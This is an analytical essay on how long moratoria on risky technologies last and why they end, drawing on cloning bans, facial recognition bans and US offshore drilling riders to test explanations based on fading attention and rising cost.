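# How long moratoria on risky technologies last, and why they end

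## What a moratorium is and the ways it can end

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional ban on a specified activity. In Roman law the term meant a delay in paying a debt, granted by imperial edict, but it now covers pauses of almost any kind. Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. Governments have suspended nuclear tests, commercial whaling, the dumping of radioactive waste at sea and, in 2026, new data centers in New York. Some of these pauses ended after a year or two, while others have lasted for decades. Fading public attention might explain why the short ones ended, as people often say, but it doesn't explain why others have lasted so long.

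Scholars had given moratoria little attention as a class until Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve of them in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*. The paper places a moratorium somewhere between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under limits, or stay forbidden permanently.

### Scope, actors and termination conditions

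Drafters of a moratorium must settle its scope, its actors and its termination conditions. The scope is the set of activities that must stop. The actors are those who adopt the moratorium and those it binds. These may be the same people, as when scientists agree among themselves to hold off, or different people, as when a legislature binds every laboratory in the country. Herzog and Parson note that this difference often determines how strongly the moratorium can be enforced, because a group that binds itself usually has only peer pressure to rely on, while an outside authority can use law or money. The termination conditions determine when the moratorium ends. They can be a date, an outside event (such as global warming passing a stated temperature), a decision rule (such as a majority vote at an annual meeting), or a combination of these.

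President Clinton's cloning bill of 1997 had all of these. Early that year a Scottish team announced Dolly, a sheep cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer, in which the nucleus of a body cell is moved into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Within ten days Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside advisers, then concluded that trying to make a child by nuclear transfer was morally unacceptable for the time being, mainly because it was unsafe, and recommended a law with an expiry date.

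The text of the resulting bill is in *Cloning [2]*, a folder of White House policy papers. The bill banned using nuclear transfer with the intent of starting a pregnancy or otherwise creating a human being, and it expressly exempted the cloning of DNA, cells, tissues and animals. It applied to every person and organization, public or private, and set a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offense, whichever was greater. It covered only transfers performed within five years of enactment. Six months before that period ended, the commission had to report on the science, the ethics and whether to continue the ban. If Congress then did nothing, the ban would expire at the end of the five years.

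Congress did not enact any federal ban on human cloning between 1997 and 2013, the period covered by *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by The New Atlantis, a journal opposed to cloning. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to stop the cloning of children, but members could not agree on whether to stop the cloning of embryos for research as well.

The wording of a ban's scope also causes trouble. An unsigned comparison of the rival bills, in the same White House folder, objected that Clinton's definition would have covered treatments for mitochondrial disease, an inherited disorder that doctors hoped to prevent by moving a nucleus into a healthy donor's egg. Greely (2002), a Stanford law professor, gave senators another example in *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely*. A Florida bill defined cloning as making a "second genetic duplicate" of a person, so making the first would presumably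 have been legal. Greely advised legislators to define cloning broadly and let an agency fill in the details, since science changes faster than statutes do. Herzog and Parson describe a general dilemma in which a broad definition blocks valuable research, but a narrow one lets new techniques escape the ban until it is mostly symbolic.

The expiry date was more popular, at least with people who wanted to protect research. The unsigned comparison listed the five-year limit as an advantage of the bill and noted that public views had already changed about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. On this view, the date protected research against public alarm that might pass, and also set a deadline for the science.

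### Three purposes

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by what their supporters want from them.

A risk-management moratorium pauses an activity so that people can find out how dangerous it is and build controls. It suits cases where the harm could be severe, nobody understands it well, and the activity is growing too fast for one laboratory's restraint to matter. To succeed, it has to stop the dangerous work while allowing the research that would measure the danger. The conditions for ending it also have to be strict enough that outsiders trust whatever decision comes next. The people who do the work often support a moratorium, some because they share the worry and others because they expect harsher rules if they refuse. The gene-splicing halt worked well partly because people mainly feared that organisms would escape from the laboratory, and scientists could improve containment without running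 the risky experiments.

In a principled-conflict moratorium, at least some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so no risk assessment will satisfy them. They would prefer a ban but accept a moratorium because they lack the votes for a ban. They therefore need allies with other motives and an outside authority to impose the moratorium. Herzog and Parson expect that the people doing the work will never volunteer to stop. Success is hard to define because a win for the opponents is a loss for the other side. At most, both sides can hope to benefit from the delay, which may calm the dispute or give scientists time to find a way around the objection, as they did when they developed sources of stem cells other than embryos.

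A bargaining moratorium is meant only to protect a negotiation. The parties know roughly what they want and expect to gain from a deal, but each could wreck the talks by taking something first. The United States and Mexico were in this position over oil reservoirs that straddle their boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, which Mexico feared American companies would drain from their own side. A treaty of 2000 barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of the new boundary for ten years, and the ban was later extended to 2014. The two governments agreed in 2012 on how to develop shared reservoirs, and American leasing in the strip began in 2014. A pause like this has to be even-handed enough for everyone to comply, and it has to last as long as the negotiation does. The nuclear test moratoria that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1958 ended too early, because testing resumed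 in 1961 after the talks had stalled. The three countries still signed a partial test ban in 1963.

Cook-Deegan (1997), in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for Clinton's bioethics commission, warned that some moratoria are really "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The main example was the prohibitions on American funding of research on fetuses and embryos. Congress wrote them into laws that routinely come up for renewal, so they were formally temporary, but Cook-Deegan judged that they were meant to be permanent.

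Federal rules required an ethics board to approve certain studies, including any on in vitro fertilization. The board ceased to exist in 1980, nobody replaced it, and federal funding for these studies stopped. The result, for some years, was a de facto moratorium, a suspension that works in practice though no one has formally declared it. Some bans therefore have no label, and where there is one, it is poor evidence of how long the ban was meant to last.

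### Agreeing on a pause for different reasons

Because a moratorium is provisional, people can honestly support one without agreeing on where it should lead. The votes in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) show how this can happen. All seventeen members of the council, which advised George W. Bush, opposed cloning to produce children. Seven would have permitted cloning embryos for medical research under regulation, seven wanted to ban it and three wanted a moratorium.

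No position had a majority at first, but ten members went on to back a permanent ban on cloning children and a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. The other seven wanted the same ban on cloning children but would have allowed regulated research. Judging by these numbers, the members who preferred a research ban seem to have settled for the moratorium.

The ten members openly acknowledged that they supported the moratorium for different reasons. Those who thought the research immoral got a partial victory and four years to persuade the country. For members who might come to support the research, the moratorium gave scientists time to collect evidence from animals and regulators time to write safeguards. The ten also argued that, without a pause, few supporters of the research would have much reason to help design the rules. In return, opponents accepted that the moratorium would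 lapse after four years unless Congress acted again, so they would have had to win a second vote to keep it.

The seven dissenters made a good argument in reply. They said that work on animals could never supply the needed understanding of human disease, and that only the research itself could show how valuable it was. If they were right, Congress would not have been much better informed after the four years than before. As risk management, the proposal looks badly scoped, because it would have stopped some of the work that could inform the decision. A member who objected to the research on principle would not have seen that as a flaw. Congress adopted neither proposal.

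California's advisory committee on cloning, on which Greely sat, got further. Its twelve members started with very different views, and after 32 months they made five unanimous recommendations, including to ban reproductive cloning and to regulate research cloning without banning it. They too agreed for mixed reasons. Every member thought the danger to the child was enough to justify a ban on reproductive cloning. Most thought a ban would be justified even if the procedure became safe, but they could not agree on why. A coalition like that holds while cloning is dangerous, but it could well split if someone shows that cloning is safe, because its members never agreed on what would justify ending the ban.

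### The endings

Similar bans can end in different ways. Sonfield (2002) listed cloning bans in California, Louisiana and Rhode Island that were all due to expire in 2003. California made its ban permanent, according to California Healthline's *Davis Signs Legislation To Bolster Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Therapeutic Cloning* (2002). Louisiana's expired in 2003, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015). Rhode Island's lasted longer, and legislators amended it in 2013. The text in the Rhode Island General Laws' *Cloning of human beings prohibited* (2023) includes the note "Expires July 7, 2017", so that ban has apparently expired too. California's law had required an advisory committee to report a year before the expiry date, which may be part of the reason its legislators acted in time.

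Louisiana's ban lapsed because nobody extended it, while California's became permanent. A moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea also became a permanent ban, on a much larger scale. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium until experts could assess the risk. The experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste. The parties extended the moratorium indefinitely in 1985 and made it a binding ban in 1993, although a second panel had found no evidence of significant harm. Herzog and Parson attribute the outcome to sustained political pressure.

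Repeal takes a deliberate act, as when Congress lifted its ban on funding fetal research in 1993 at Clinton's urging. But within three years a new Congress had barred funding for research that destroys embryos, through a funding rider, a clause in a yearly budget law that forbids spending public money on an activity. Congress was still renewing the rider every year when Herzog and Parson wrote.

The rider is also an example of narrowing, where a ban stays formally in force but restricts less than it did. President Bush read its wording as allowing him to fund work on stem cells that other people had already taken from embryos, and President Obama extended the funding to newer cell lines, all while the rider stayed in place. Exceptions, new definitions, weak enforcement and new techniques that the drafters didn't foresee can all narrow a ban.

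In the case of gene splicing, enforceable guidelines replaced the scientists' moratorium. The guidelines were strict at first, but regulators relaxed them as it became clear that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

Last, a moratorium can end when disobedience spreads. In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan. Its environment minister answered complaints by saying that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it. The other parties still adopted the permanent ban before the end of the year, so open defiance by one country is evidently not enough to end a moratorium.

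Erosion is the weakening of a ban for any reason other than a considered decision that the risk is now under control. A ban has normally eroded if it lapses, is repealed or narrowed, or if more and more people disobey it. Hardening is the opposite of erosion.

When rules replace a moratorium, the change could count as success or as erosion. The gene splicing moratorium succeeded because scientists and officials sorted experiments by expected danger and matched them with suitable containment, so the prohibition ended while control of the danger continued. A critic could fairly call the end of the bird flu moratorium erosion. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused experiments that made the H5N1 virus transmissible between mammals. Early in 2013 they announced that they would resume in countries that had approved guidelines. By then the risk assessment that the US National Institutes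 of Health had called for was still unfinished, and most countries, including the United States, had no specific rules for the work.

The definition fits moral bans less well. Someone who thinks it is wrong to destroy an embryo does not see the problem as a risk that could be controlled, and will regard any loosening of the ban as erosion. Supporters of the 1993 repeal, however, would say they had considered the question and decided it.

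A renewable ban expires unless someone extends it, as Clinton's would have done after five years, whereas a standing ban stays in force until someone repeals it. Neglect or deadlock would therefore end a renewable ban but can keep a standing one in force.

There are roughly four views of why bans end or persist. The first is that bans lapse because voters, journalists and politicians move on to other issues and nobody is left to defend the bans. The second is that bans end when keeping them means giving up too much, even if everyone still remembers the danger. The third is that bans end as originally intended, because someone has assessed the risk and found it tolerable or learned to control it. The fourth is that bans tend to outlast the concern that produced them, because lifting a ban takes effort and few people have enough reason to make it.

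## The view that bans lapse because public attention fades

The claim that bans fail because people forget about them is really an argument with several steps:

1. Governments and companies adopt bans when public alarm is high.
2. The alarm fades, whether or not the danger does.
3. Support for a ban depends on the alarm behind it.
4. The people who want the banned activity back do not lose interest.
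5. So the ban weakens. Nobody renews it, or its opponents manage to repeal or narrow it.

Public attention often does prompt bans, as when Clinton responded quickly to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. But in 1974, biologists stopped gene-splicing experiments because of their own worries, before most of the public had heard of the technique.

The third premise looks more doubtful, because a law can stay in force without anyone thinking about it. The fourth premise matters less for a ban that must be renewed, which can lapse even if its opponents have forgotten it too. For a standing ban, the argument holds only if opponents keep pushing for repeal after the public loses interest.

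### Downs's five stages

The second premise comes mainly from *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), an essay in the magazine The Public Interest. Anthony Downs, an American economist, asked how long the public's sudden interest in the environment would last. He answered by describing a cycle of five stages that he thought most big domestic problems in the United States went through.

In the first stage a bad condition exists, but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed about it. Conditions are usually worse then than when the public finds out. The second stage often starts with a dramatic event, which leaves people alarmed but confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. In the third they slowly realize how much money a solution would take and how much large groups would have to sacrifice. Smog, for instance, comes partly from cars that millions of people rely on. Interest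 declines in the fourth stage, and in the fifth the issue gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs described three reactions that cause public attention to decline. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the problem and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage and draws attention because it is new. Of the three reactions, only boredom is close to forgetting. Discouragement and the sense of threat come from learning how much a solution would cost, so Downs's account overlaps with the view that bans end when they cost too much. It also overlaps with fatigue, which is a separate question from attention.

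Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, and these tend to share three features. Only a minority of people suffer from them, usually less than 15 percent of the population. The social arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problems are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being so. This last feature matters because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment" (quoted in Simonpoli 2023, a study guide for politics students).

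These conditions fit some banned technologies much better than others. Police facial recognition is a good candidate for the cycle because few people expect a computer to mistake them for a criminal, while police forces and software companies benefit from the technology. Nuclear testing is a poor candidate because its fallout could reach anyone. Downs's theory therefore gives no reason to expect attention to fade at the same rate for every ban.

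People use Downs's essay to support the premise that public attention fades, but it also contains evidence against the premise that policies then lapse. Downs argued that the institutions and programs governments create during the alarm "almost always persist", and that the issue keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before anyone discovered it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency from the War on Poverty of the 1960s, which was still running programs in 1972 although poverty had faded as a central issue.

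### How fast attention fades

Downs gave no rates of decay. Researchers who study collective memory have since estimated some, for things whose popularity is easy to count. Their model, from 2019, divides attention into two kinds. People talk about something new, and the talk dies away fast. Some of the talk also leaves records, which people go on consulting, and attention from the records dies away slowly. Total attention after t years is:

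S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

Here N is the initial attention, p is the rate at which talk dies out, r is the rate at which talk turns into records, and q is the rate at which those records lose attention.

Suppose p is 0.75 a year, r is 0.10 and q is 0.05, one of the settings the researchers used to illustrate the curve. With N set to 1, the formula becomes 0.875e^(−0.85t) + 0.125e^(−0.05t). Attention falls to 49 percent of its starting level after one year, 27 percent after two, 11 percent after five and 8 percent after ten. If it had halved every year, only 0.1 percent would be left after ten.

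The researchers fitted the curve to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents, and to the online popularity of songs, films and athletes. The curve generally fitted better than two older formulas. Records overtook conversation as the main source of attention after roughly five to ten years for songs, films and papers, and after 15 to 30 years for athletes.

This is decent support for the second premise, at least for the shape of the decline. The rates may not apply, since attention to a frightening technology could fade faster or slower than attention to a hit song. If support for a ban did follow such a curve, the ban would be in most danger in its first two or three years. A ban that had lasted five years would have little further support to lose. The curve also only goes down, whereas attention to public issues can return. News coverage of climate change,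 for example, has risen and fallen several times.

### What the US government did after concern peaked

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the structure of the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes to federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982. Each change was an initiation (a new organization), a succession (one organization replacing another) or a termination (an abolition with no replacement). They reasoned that reorganizing an agency takes an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow without any politician paying attention to it.

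Activity turned out to be cyclical. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, although some peaks were much sharper than others. The 1970s accounted for 67 percent of the changes in environmental organizations but only 29 percent of those in natural resources.

To compare this with public concern, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve policy areas that people mentioned, concern and activity peaked in the same decade. In another four, including Downs's own example, the environment, activity peaked in the decade after concern did. Activity peaked first only in social welfare. This supports the first premise, that governments act when the public is worried, or somewhat later.

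Activity fell after the peaks, but not to its old level, which gives the view less support. Peters and Hogwood report that in five policy areas activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is less reliable than it looks. They count education among the five, but in their own data education peaked in the 1970s, the last decade they covered, so they had no later activity to measure. Housing peaked in the 1940s and had about as much activity before the peak as after it.

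In commerce, successions, or replacements, rose from 38 percent of the changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. Terminations also increased in some areas, including defense and the environment, after the burst of new organizations, but replacement was more typical. If support for a policy depended on alarm, one would expect many more outright abolitions once the alarm had passed.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public learns the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If the public learns it afterwards, the government has already created agencies and programs in response to the burst of interest. These do not end automatically when people get bored, because they have employees and clients who will defend them.

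A standing ban has some of the same protection as an agency, but the comparison is limited. A ban with an expiry date ends on its own, and many bans have no staff, budget or clients, so nobody's job depends on keeping them. A count by decades would also miss a ban that a city adopted one year and repealed two years later, which is roughly what happened with facial recognition.

### The facial recognition bans

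Police use facial recognition software mainly to search a database of faces for a likely match to a photo of an unknown person. Tests have found some of the software less accurate for people of color, and police have wrongly arrested several Black men after false matches. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using the technology. At least 16 more municipalities followed within three years, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

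Many of the bans on facial recognition came in 2020, during or after the protests over the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police. Portland, Oregon, went furthest, with a ban that also covered private businesses (Kohne and Kocsis, 2020, *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*). In June 2020, Amazon barred police from using its face-matching software, Rekognition, for one year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules.

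This is the strongest case for the fading-attention view, because the alarm was intense and the first reversals came soon after. Simonpoli uses Floyd's murder as an example of Downs's cycle, recalling that celebrities and ordinary users filled social media with support in the early summer of 2020 and that the support faded within months. This is Simonpoli's impression rather than a measurement, but few people who lived through that year would dispute it.

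Virginia banned local and campus police from using facial recognition in 2021, and a year later replaced the ban with rules. New Orleans adopted its ban in late 2020. Metz reported in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that six of the seven council members voted for it, with one absent. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software again for a list of violent crimes. California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from 2020. A bill to make that ban permanent failed in the state senate in 2022, leaving the ban to expire at the end of the year. Vermont kept its ban but in 2021 added an exception for investigating sex crimes against children.

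Within about three years of San Francisco's vote, one ban had been replaced by rules, one had been repealed, one was due to lapse and one had been narrowed. Accounts differ on how much New Orleans loosened its ban. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reports that police need a judge's approval for each use. According to Metz, a requirement for court approval failed in July, and in August the council passed a weaker amendment that required quarterly reports but no judge's approval. Metz's account is probably right, since it gives the fuller history of the votes.

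Some of the bans' weaknesses were there from the beginning. In January 2021, The Markup reported that police in several Massachusetts cities with bans could still get facial recognition matches from outside their departments. Easthampton's ban let police use a match from another law enforcement agency, but not from a business. Northampton's police chief thought his department could use both, while a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the law contained no such exceptions. Fading attention can't have caused gaps that existed while the protests were still recent, although it may have made them easier to leave unfixed.

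The history of facial recognition bans strongly supports the fourth premise, that opponents stay interested. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters report, says that Virginia passed its ban with little input from software developers. The next year, their lobbyists came prepared. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate behind the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. One of them, Clearview AI, had a new reason to care about police customers, because it had just settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main product to private companies in the United States. The industry's trade group, the Security Industry Association, also tracked the reversals and presented them as a trend in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022).

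### Forgetting or fear of crime

The trade group's title suggests a different explanation, that people had become more afraid of crime and had not forgotten about surveillance. New Orleans is the best place to compare the two explanations. When the council passed the ban, murders had fallen to their lowest level in decades, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. It also helped the ban that the police department had just admitted to hiding its use of facial recognition for years, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2022) noted when it opposed the repeal. Homicide reports rose 67 percent over the next two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent told reporters that the department needed the technology to solve the crimes.

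The repeal met organized opposition, which would be unlikely if the city had simply forgotten why it had a ban. Ten national organizations urged the council to strengthen the ban, local activists campaigned for it, and two council members voted against the repeal. The council members were clearly aware of the issue when they voted. This opposition doesn't show how much ordinary residents were still thinking about surveillance, and none of these accounts uses polls or search data to track that.

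Crime competed with surveillance for public attention, and it also gave the police a reason to ask for the software back. A defender of the fading-attention view could say that crime was the new issue that pushes the old one aside in Downs's fourth stage. A remark to Metz by Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, partly supports this reading. He said that American politics swings between fear of government surveillance and fear of crime. But a scandal over school funding could also have pushed surveillance out of the news, and it would not have given the police a reason to ask for the software.

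The case of West Lafayette, Indiana, supports the same conclusion. Officials there twice failed to pass a ban in the months before May 2022, citing the technology's value in investigations. The city had no earlier ban for people to forget, so the same argument was evidently persuasive on its own.

Fear of crime was apparently enough to persuade the New Orleans council to repeal its ban on facial recognition without evidence that the software would reduce violence. The ACLU of Louisiana said that both the police and the repeal's sponsors had admitted they had no such evidence.

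California's ban lapsed after its supporters tried and failed to extend it, so it was not forgotten. State senators had added an expiry date, which made the ban easier to defeat because opponents only had to block an extension rather than pass a repeal. An ACLU lawyer blamed the failure on resistance from law enforcement and news reports about shoplifting and smash-and-grab robberies.

A third possible explanation for Virginia is that legislators decided the risk had become manageable, which would not count as erosion. Federal testing had shown large improvements in accuracy across the industry, and tests by the Department of Homeland Security found little variation by skin tone or gender. Virginia's new law required facial recognition software to score at least 98 percent in a federal accuracy test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. It also prohibited real-time surveillance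 and did not allow a match to serve as probable cause for a warrant.

That reading is too generous to be a full explanation. Another federal agency, the General Services Administration, reported in 2022 that major facial recognition tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans in its own tests. Better accuracy also resolves only one of the objections. When San Francisco passed its ban, the chairman of Oakland's privacy commission told Fortune (2019) that the biggest worry was that the software would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance".

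Rising crime therefore explains the New Orleans repeal better than fading attention does, and it probably explains much of what happened in California. In Virginia, lobbying and improved software mattered as well. The decline in alarm after 2020 may have made all of these changes easier, since it is hard to imagine the New Orleans council voting for the repeal in June 2020. But the number of bans that survived is a further problem for fading attention as a complete explanation.

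### The bans that survived

Roughly two dozen communities and states had adopted some kind of ban by 2022, and press reports from that year name only the four reversals and exceptions described above. The protests faded from the news everywhere, so if fading attention were enough to end a ban, far more bans should have ended. In late 2026, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, from the New York campaign Ban the Scan, still cited Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as cities with bans.

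Amazon's one-year halt on sales to the police also continued past its planned end in June 2021. Congress had passed no rules, and Amazon could have resumed sales without anyone's permission, but in May 2021 it extended the halt until further notice.

Some surviving bans are weaker than they look. The 48 Hills opinion article *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* argues that San Francisco's ban has become ineffective, partly because voters expanded police powers in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. If so, the public helped weaken the ban by voting, which doesn't fit the view that bans lapse because attention fades.

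In New Orleans, limits on police facial recognition also failed after a repeal. The 2022 ordinance allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime, but a nonprofit called Project NOLA sent police live alerts from a network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras. EPIC describes this as a clear violation of the ordinance. The council then considered allowing live facial recognition widely. Inattention may have done damage here, since the breach went on for some time before the practice stopped.

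By 2026 attention had returned, as Downs's fifth stage allows. In September, Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police had stopped using facial recognition under a department ban. The same month, members of Congress reintroduced a bill for a federal moratorium (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and make some grants conditional on states passing their own bans.

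Cities were also turning against cameras that read license plates. Tempe banned them in October (De Young, 2026, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*). In November, San Diego's council voted to remove its plate readers after several members changed their minds. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, connect the decision with growing concern about privacy and police abuse.

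Berkeley's council banned police use of tear gas in 2020, during the same wave of police reform, and voted 5 to 4 in September 2026 to keep the ban (Raguso, 2026, *Divided Berkeley council upholds police tear gas ban*). The ban survived even though six years is, by almost any estimate, long enough for the original alarm to have faded. The narrow vote suggests that support had weakened, or at least that opponents had not given up.

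The fourth premise is true of both sides. Police departments and software companies kept working on the issue after the protests ended, and so did the ACLU, EPIC and the 27 organizations behind the New York campaign, which was backing four state bills in 2026. The argument from fading attention assumes that a ban's supporters are mostly members of the public who will lose interest. A ban that also has organized supporters can still have defenders after the public loses interest.

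## The view that bans fall when they become costly to keep

On this view, most bans last only until people would give up a lot by keeping them, whether or not anyone has forgotten the danger. The New Orleans council, for example, knew why the city had banned facial recognition but repealed the ban because rising crime made the technology seem more useful.

The benefit of a banned activity can grow because the price of what it produces rises, as the price of oil did in 2008. It can also grow if a new use appears, a competitor adopts the technology, or the technology gets cheaper. These changes differ from fatigue, in which the burden stays the same but people become less willing to bear it.

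If this view is right, bans should end soon after the cost of keeping them jumps, and a ban that costs almost nothing should last more or less indefinitely. But news of high prices can displace coverage of the old danger, so this view often predicts the same ending as the view that bans fall when attention to the danger fades.

### Why a few firms can beat a large public

The usual account of the mechanism comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who summarized it in *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics. Olson argued that people with a common interest often won't act on it, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it. Economists had previously assumed that they would act.

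Suppose n identical members of a group would share a benefit worth V, and winning it takes a campaign that costs C. A member who pays for the whole campaign gets back only V/n, so it is worth doing alone only if:

V/n > C

With two members, each gets half of the benefit. With a million members, each gets a millionth.

Suppose a ban costs two firms $50 million a year each and is worth $40 a year to each of five million residents. A campaign for or against the ban costs $2 million. The residents have more at stake in total, $200 million against $100 million, but no resident would spend $2 million to protect $40, while either firm would pay for a whole campaign. Now suppose prices are low, so that lifting the ban would earn each firm only $500,000. Their combined gain would be less than the cost of a campaign, so they would leave the ban alone. A rise in prices can therefore end a ban even if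 no resident changes their mind.

Large groups sometimes organize. Olson attributed this to selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Some unions can make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals, certification and insurance. Most consumers, taxpayers and unemployed people have no comparable incentives.

The theory only partly fits the facial recognition bans. It explains why software companies came to Virginia prepared, but not why the ACLU and its allies kept campaigning when their supporters would have had the same privacy without donating. Some people evidently donate out of conviction.

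Olson also noted that established groups have selective incentives more often than would-be entrants to a market do. If a government bans a new technology before anyone has built a business on it, the firms that would have profited may not exist yet, so nobody lobbies for them.

### Rivals

Competition can increase the losses from a ban. A pause mostly delays the benefit if nobody else uses the technology, but if a rival goes ahead, the rival may take the benefit for good, as Mexico feared would happen with the oil under its boundary with the United States. Each side may then drop a restraint that both would have preferred to keep.

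People can argue against a ban by pointing to a rival without much evidence that the rival would gain anything. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, argues that a field crushed by regulation in one country usually doesn't move to another, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities and is hard to rebuild elsewhere. For example, when American regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomical, reactor research slowed worldwide, and countries that build reactors today still use designs developed before 1970.

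The essay concedes that copying is much easier than inventing. Rivalry should therefore put more pressure on a ban when the technology already works and a competitor only has to buy or copy it. Offshore oil drilling is an example, since any country with a coastline can hire the rigs.

### Offshore drilling in the United States

In January 1969 a well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, and the oil fouled miles of beaches. California stopped granting new oil leases in state waters. Congress did not restrict leasing in federal waters until more than twelve years later, after Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, set out to open far more of the coast to drilling.

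Every year from fiscal 1982 to fiscal 2008, Congress attached a rider to the Interior Department's budget that forbade spending on offshore oil and gas leasing in specified areas (Hagerty 2011, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, Congressional Research Service). Each rider lasted a year, so supporters had to get a new one passed every year, which they did 27 times.

The riders closed 54 million acres in 1984, only 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and some 84 million in 1990. Cost does not explain this pattern well. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which made a ban cheaper, yet the riders stayed small for two more years. The jump to 84 million acres came in the first budget after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, so alarm probably mattered more than cost. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush added a separate order that closed much of the coast,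 and President Clinton extended it to 2012.

Organized interests were on both sides of the ban. Its supporters argued that drilling threatened coastal tourism as well as the environment, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service. Hotel owners are easier to organize than the general public, and hotels are an important industry in Florida. Alaska's congressional delegation, by contrast, asked Congress to drop the North Aleutian Basin from the ban, and Congress did so in 2003.

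Crude oil then nearly doubled in price within a year, reaching record levels by August 2008 (Humphries 2008, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*). President George W. Bush had lifted most of the executive ban on July 14. In early September, a *Background Briefing* (2008) reported that the riders still closed nearly 86 percent of the federal offshore area and that high gas prices were driving the push to let them lapse. Congress let them expire on September 30.

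According to Hagerty, supporters of drilling also argued that other coastal countries were opening their waters and that the United States should not fall behind in the race for offshore resources. The banking crisis that autumn increased demand for anything that might help the economy.

This case supports the cost view about as strongly as any. Nothing suggests that people had forgotten oil spills, and the ban had been renewed 26 times before it ended within months of a record price. The form of the ban also mattered, as it did with California's body-camera ban. Because this ban had to be renewed, opponents only had to make renewal too awkward for politicians facing an election in November.

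By March 2009, when Congress passed the rest of that year's budget, oil cost less than half its peak price. If cost alone decided whether bans last, the riders should have returned, but they did not. Once a ban that needs regular renewal has lapsed, its supporters have to start over, and inertia works against them.

The benefits of ending the ban were also slow to arrive. By May 2011 the government had held no lease sales in the reopened areas and had removed a planned sale off Virginia from its schedule. New offshore fields take years to produce oil, so ending the ban could not have lowered prices in 2008. Congress responded to fuel prices at the time, which were a poor measure of what the ban cost drivers.

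The part of the ban covering most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico near Florida survived the price spike. Congress had closed that area until 2022 in a 2006 law that also opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf. Because the closure had years left to run, supporters did not need to defend it in 2008. In 2020 President Trump, who generally favored drilling, extended it to 2032. The closure seems to have lasted, despite the value of the oil, because its end date was further off and because the tourist industry had votes in a swing state.

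On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. In late May the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order in June after companies that serviced the rigs sued. The department issued a new suspension on July 12 and lifted it on October 12, about seven weeks before it was due to expire.

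The 2010 spill was much worse than Santa Barbara's, yet the pause that followed lasted less than five months. Cost explains this better than fading attention does, since oil had been pouring into the Gulf until the middle of July. The yearly riders had mostly stopped companies from leasing new areas, whereas the 2010 suspension idled working rigs, whose owners and crews knew what they were losing. But the department did issue new safety rules, and it said it lifted the suspension because they had reduced the risk. The case therefore supports this view about as well as it supports the view that bans end when someone has brought the danger under control.

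### Nuclear power

Bans on nuclear power are useful to compare because several governments adopted similar ones and then faced different changes in prices, climate policy and demand.

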